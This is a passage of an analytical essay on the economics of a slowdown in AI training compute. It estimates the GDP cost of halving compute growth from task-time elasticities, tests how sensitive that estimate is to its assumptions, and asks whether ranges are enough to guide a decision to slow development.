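Measuring some of the missing elasticities requires experiments. To find out whether compute or people limit AI research, a company could randomly vary how many researchers and how much compute each team gets. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI agents in place of the human researchers. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Suppose they answer 1.2, 1.3 and 1.9 times as much. The 1.9 is more than the 1.56 that comes from multiplying the separate gains, which would be evidence that each input is holding the other back.

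Measuring the effect of capability on work requires a larger version of Merali's experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers. Merali estimated that ten times the compute reduces the time taken by about 6 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that large, the experiment would have needed close to 4,000 participants, about seven and a half times as many as it had. The models in the larger experiment would also have to differ only in training compute.

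A longer trial could randomly assign whole offices an older or a newer model for a year and compare their finished products, sales and costs. Randomising offices instead of individuals would also measure the delays that occur when fast workers wait for slow reviewers. The trial still wouldn't show the effect on the whole economy. If one insurer sells more because its staff have a better model, some of those sales may be taken from another insurer. Economists would have to model the economy-wide effect, because a national economy has no control group.

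### What would slowing compute cost?

In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asks how much GDP and capability growth people would lose if companies stopped or heavily slowed the training of frontier models, and reports that they had not seen great analysis of the question. During the pause the post describes, developers could still fine-tune existing models, improve the software around them and reorganise work to use them better. Estimating the loss by comparing continued training with a world without AI would therefore greatly overstate it.

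In a simpler case, training compute grows half as fast as usual for five years, and the outcome is US GDP in the fifth year. Without the slowdown, compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Halving the logarithmic growth rate reduces this to 2.12-fold a year, because 2.12 × 2.12 is about 4.5.

Merali's experiment with translators gives an elasticity of task time to compute of −0.057. After five years,

without the slowdown: 4.5^5 = 1,845, and 1,845^(−0.057) = 0.65

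with the slowdown: 2.12^5 = 43, and 43^(−0.057) = 0.81

Tasks take 35 per cent less time than today without the slowdown and 19 per cent less with it. The difference is nearly 16 per cent of today's task time. If the affected tasks make up 5 per cent of output, the loss is

0.05 × 0.156 = 0.008

or 0.8 per cent of GDP. If they make up 20 per cent, it is about 3 per cent. These shares are close to Acemoglu's figures for the tasks where AI would be profitable (4.6 per cent) and for all exposed tasks (19.9 per cent).

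With US GDP at around $30 trillion, the loss in the fifth year would be between $230 billion and $930 billion. Losses would be smaller in earlier years, and the five-year total would be between 2.6 and 10 per cent of one year's GDP. If compute then returned to its old growth rate, it would stay two and a half years behind the original path, so some losses would continue.

### Where the calculation goes beyond the evidence

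The starting assumption of 4.5-fold growth is already doubtful, because GPT-5 and most of the 2026 Claude models fell short of that trend. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that releasing a model a hundred times larger every three years might be feasible, but would require computing capacity to grow an ambitious fivefold each year. If training compute would have stayed flat anyway, halving its growth would not reduce the benefits.

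The elasticity may include some of the benefit of better methods and data, and Merali's other estimates are smaller. Applying any of these estimates to the whole economy assumes that short tasks with a chatbot are representative of very different kinds of work. Merali notes that translation is one of the occupations most exposed to AI.

The extrapolation is the largest leap. A factor of 1,845 is 3.3 orders of magnitude, while the models the translators used spanned just over two. The new range also starts above the old one. If training runs begin at 10^26 FLOP, five years of growth takes them to nearly 2 × 10^29, more than four orders of magnitude above the largest model in the experiment. By then AI might do most translation without a translator, in which case the time a person takes with a chatbot would no longer be the right measure.

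The calculation also follows only one route through the network. In Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown model, slower growth in compute for experiments also slows progress in methods. They put this effect at 0.95, so the combined elasticity would be −0.057 × 1.95 = −0.11, and the losses would be about 40 per cent larger. But a rule that limited only training might move chips into experiments or inference. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's warning that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers further towards reinforcement learning. A rule that overlooked reinforcement learning would reduce capability by less than the calculation suggests.

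The last steps from task time to GDP assume that firms adopt each new model immediately and that saving time on a task saves the same share of its cost. Acemoglu adjusted for the second assumption by counting only labour's 57 per cent of the cost of affected tasks. Poor substitution between tasks matters less here because the savings are modest. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the loss at a 20 per cent share is still a little over 3 per cent. GDP also leaves out free use, health and the harm that a slowdown is meant to prevent.

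| Change to the calculation | Loss if affected tasks are 5% of output | Loss if they are 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Translators' elasticity from the logarithm of time (−0.041) | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Consultants, analysts and managers (−0.026) | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Only labour costs fall | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| Progress in methods slows too | 1.1% | 4.5% |
| Training compute would have been flat anyway | 0 | 0 |

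Each row changes one assumption and keeps the rest. Statistical error adds to the spread. The 95 per cent interval for the −0.041 estimate alone gives losses from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent in the first column and from 0.7 to 3.6 per cent in the second. For consultants, analysts and managers, the interval includes zero, so that experiment doesn't establish that the slowdown causes any loss.

### Are bounds and scenarios enough?

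Arguably, nobody will ever meet all six conditions. The relationship between compute and work changes as AI improves, so by the time researchers have measured it for one generation of models, companies are selling the next. Governments and companies also can't wait ten years to see the effect on GDP before deciding whether to slow AI development. On this view, forecasters should work out a plausible range, describe a few scenarios and rely on judgement for the rest.

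Costa takes a similar position, although his audit mostly lists gaps. He says forecasters don't have to wait for perfect measurement, as long as they show where the extrapolation begins. His minimum requirements include the exact target, the version of each test, the systems that connect the variables, an account of missing data, and a checking plan that nobody can change afterwards. A forecaster could meet all of these today, even with poor estimates.

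Whether a range is enough depends on the decision. Suppose the five-year slowdown would cost between 2.6 and 10 per cent of one year's GDP, and its purpose is to prevent a disaster that would destroy the equivalent of ten years' GDP. Making the disaster one percentage point less likely is worth 10 per cent of one year's GDP, which covers even the highest cost. Someone who thinks the slowdown would reduce the risk by five points therefore doesn't need a better estimate of the cost. A better estimate would matter to someone who expects a reduction of half a point, worth 5 per cent of one year's GDP, because the slowdown would be worthwhile at the low end of the range but not at the high end.

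But the 10 per cent has to be a real upper bound, and the calculation above doesn't provide one because it leaves out faster research, new products and the possibility that AI takes over entire jobs. If a slowdown turned Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030 into their substantial one, output would be 18 per cent lower in that year alone. Nobody has established whether halving the growth of compute would do this. Scenarios can't replace a bound here, because they describe what might happen without showing which outcomes a given change in compute could cause.

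A bound therefore needs some of the same evidence as a point estimate, though less of it. An upper limit on how many jobs AI could take over in five years would narrow the range of estimates for the benefits lost to a slowdown, even if the elasticity of task time stayed uncertain. Companies could help sooner by publishing their current training compute and how fast they expect it to grow. A slowdown that only limits growth nobody was planning would sacrifice very little benefit, and the companies already have the figures needed to check this.
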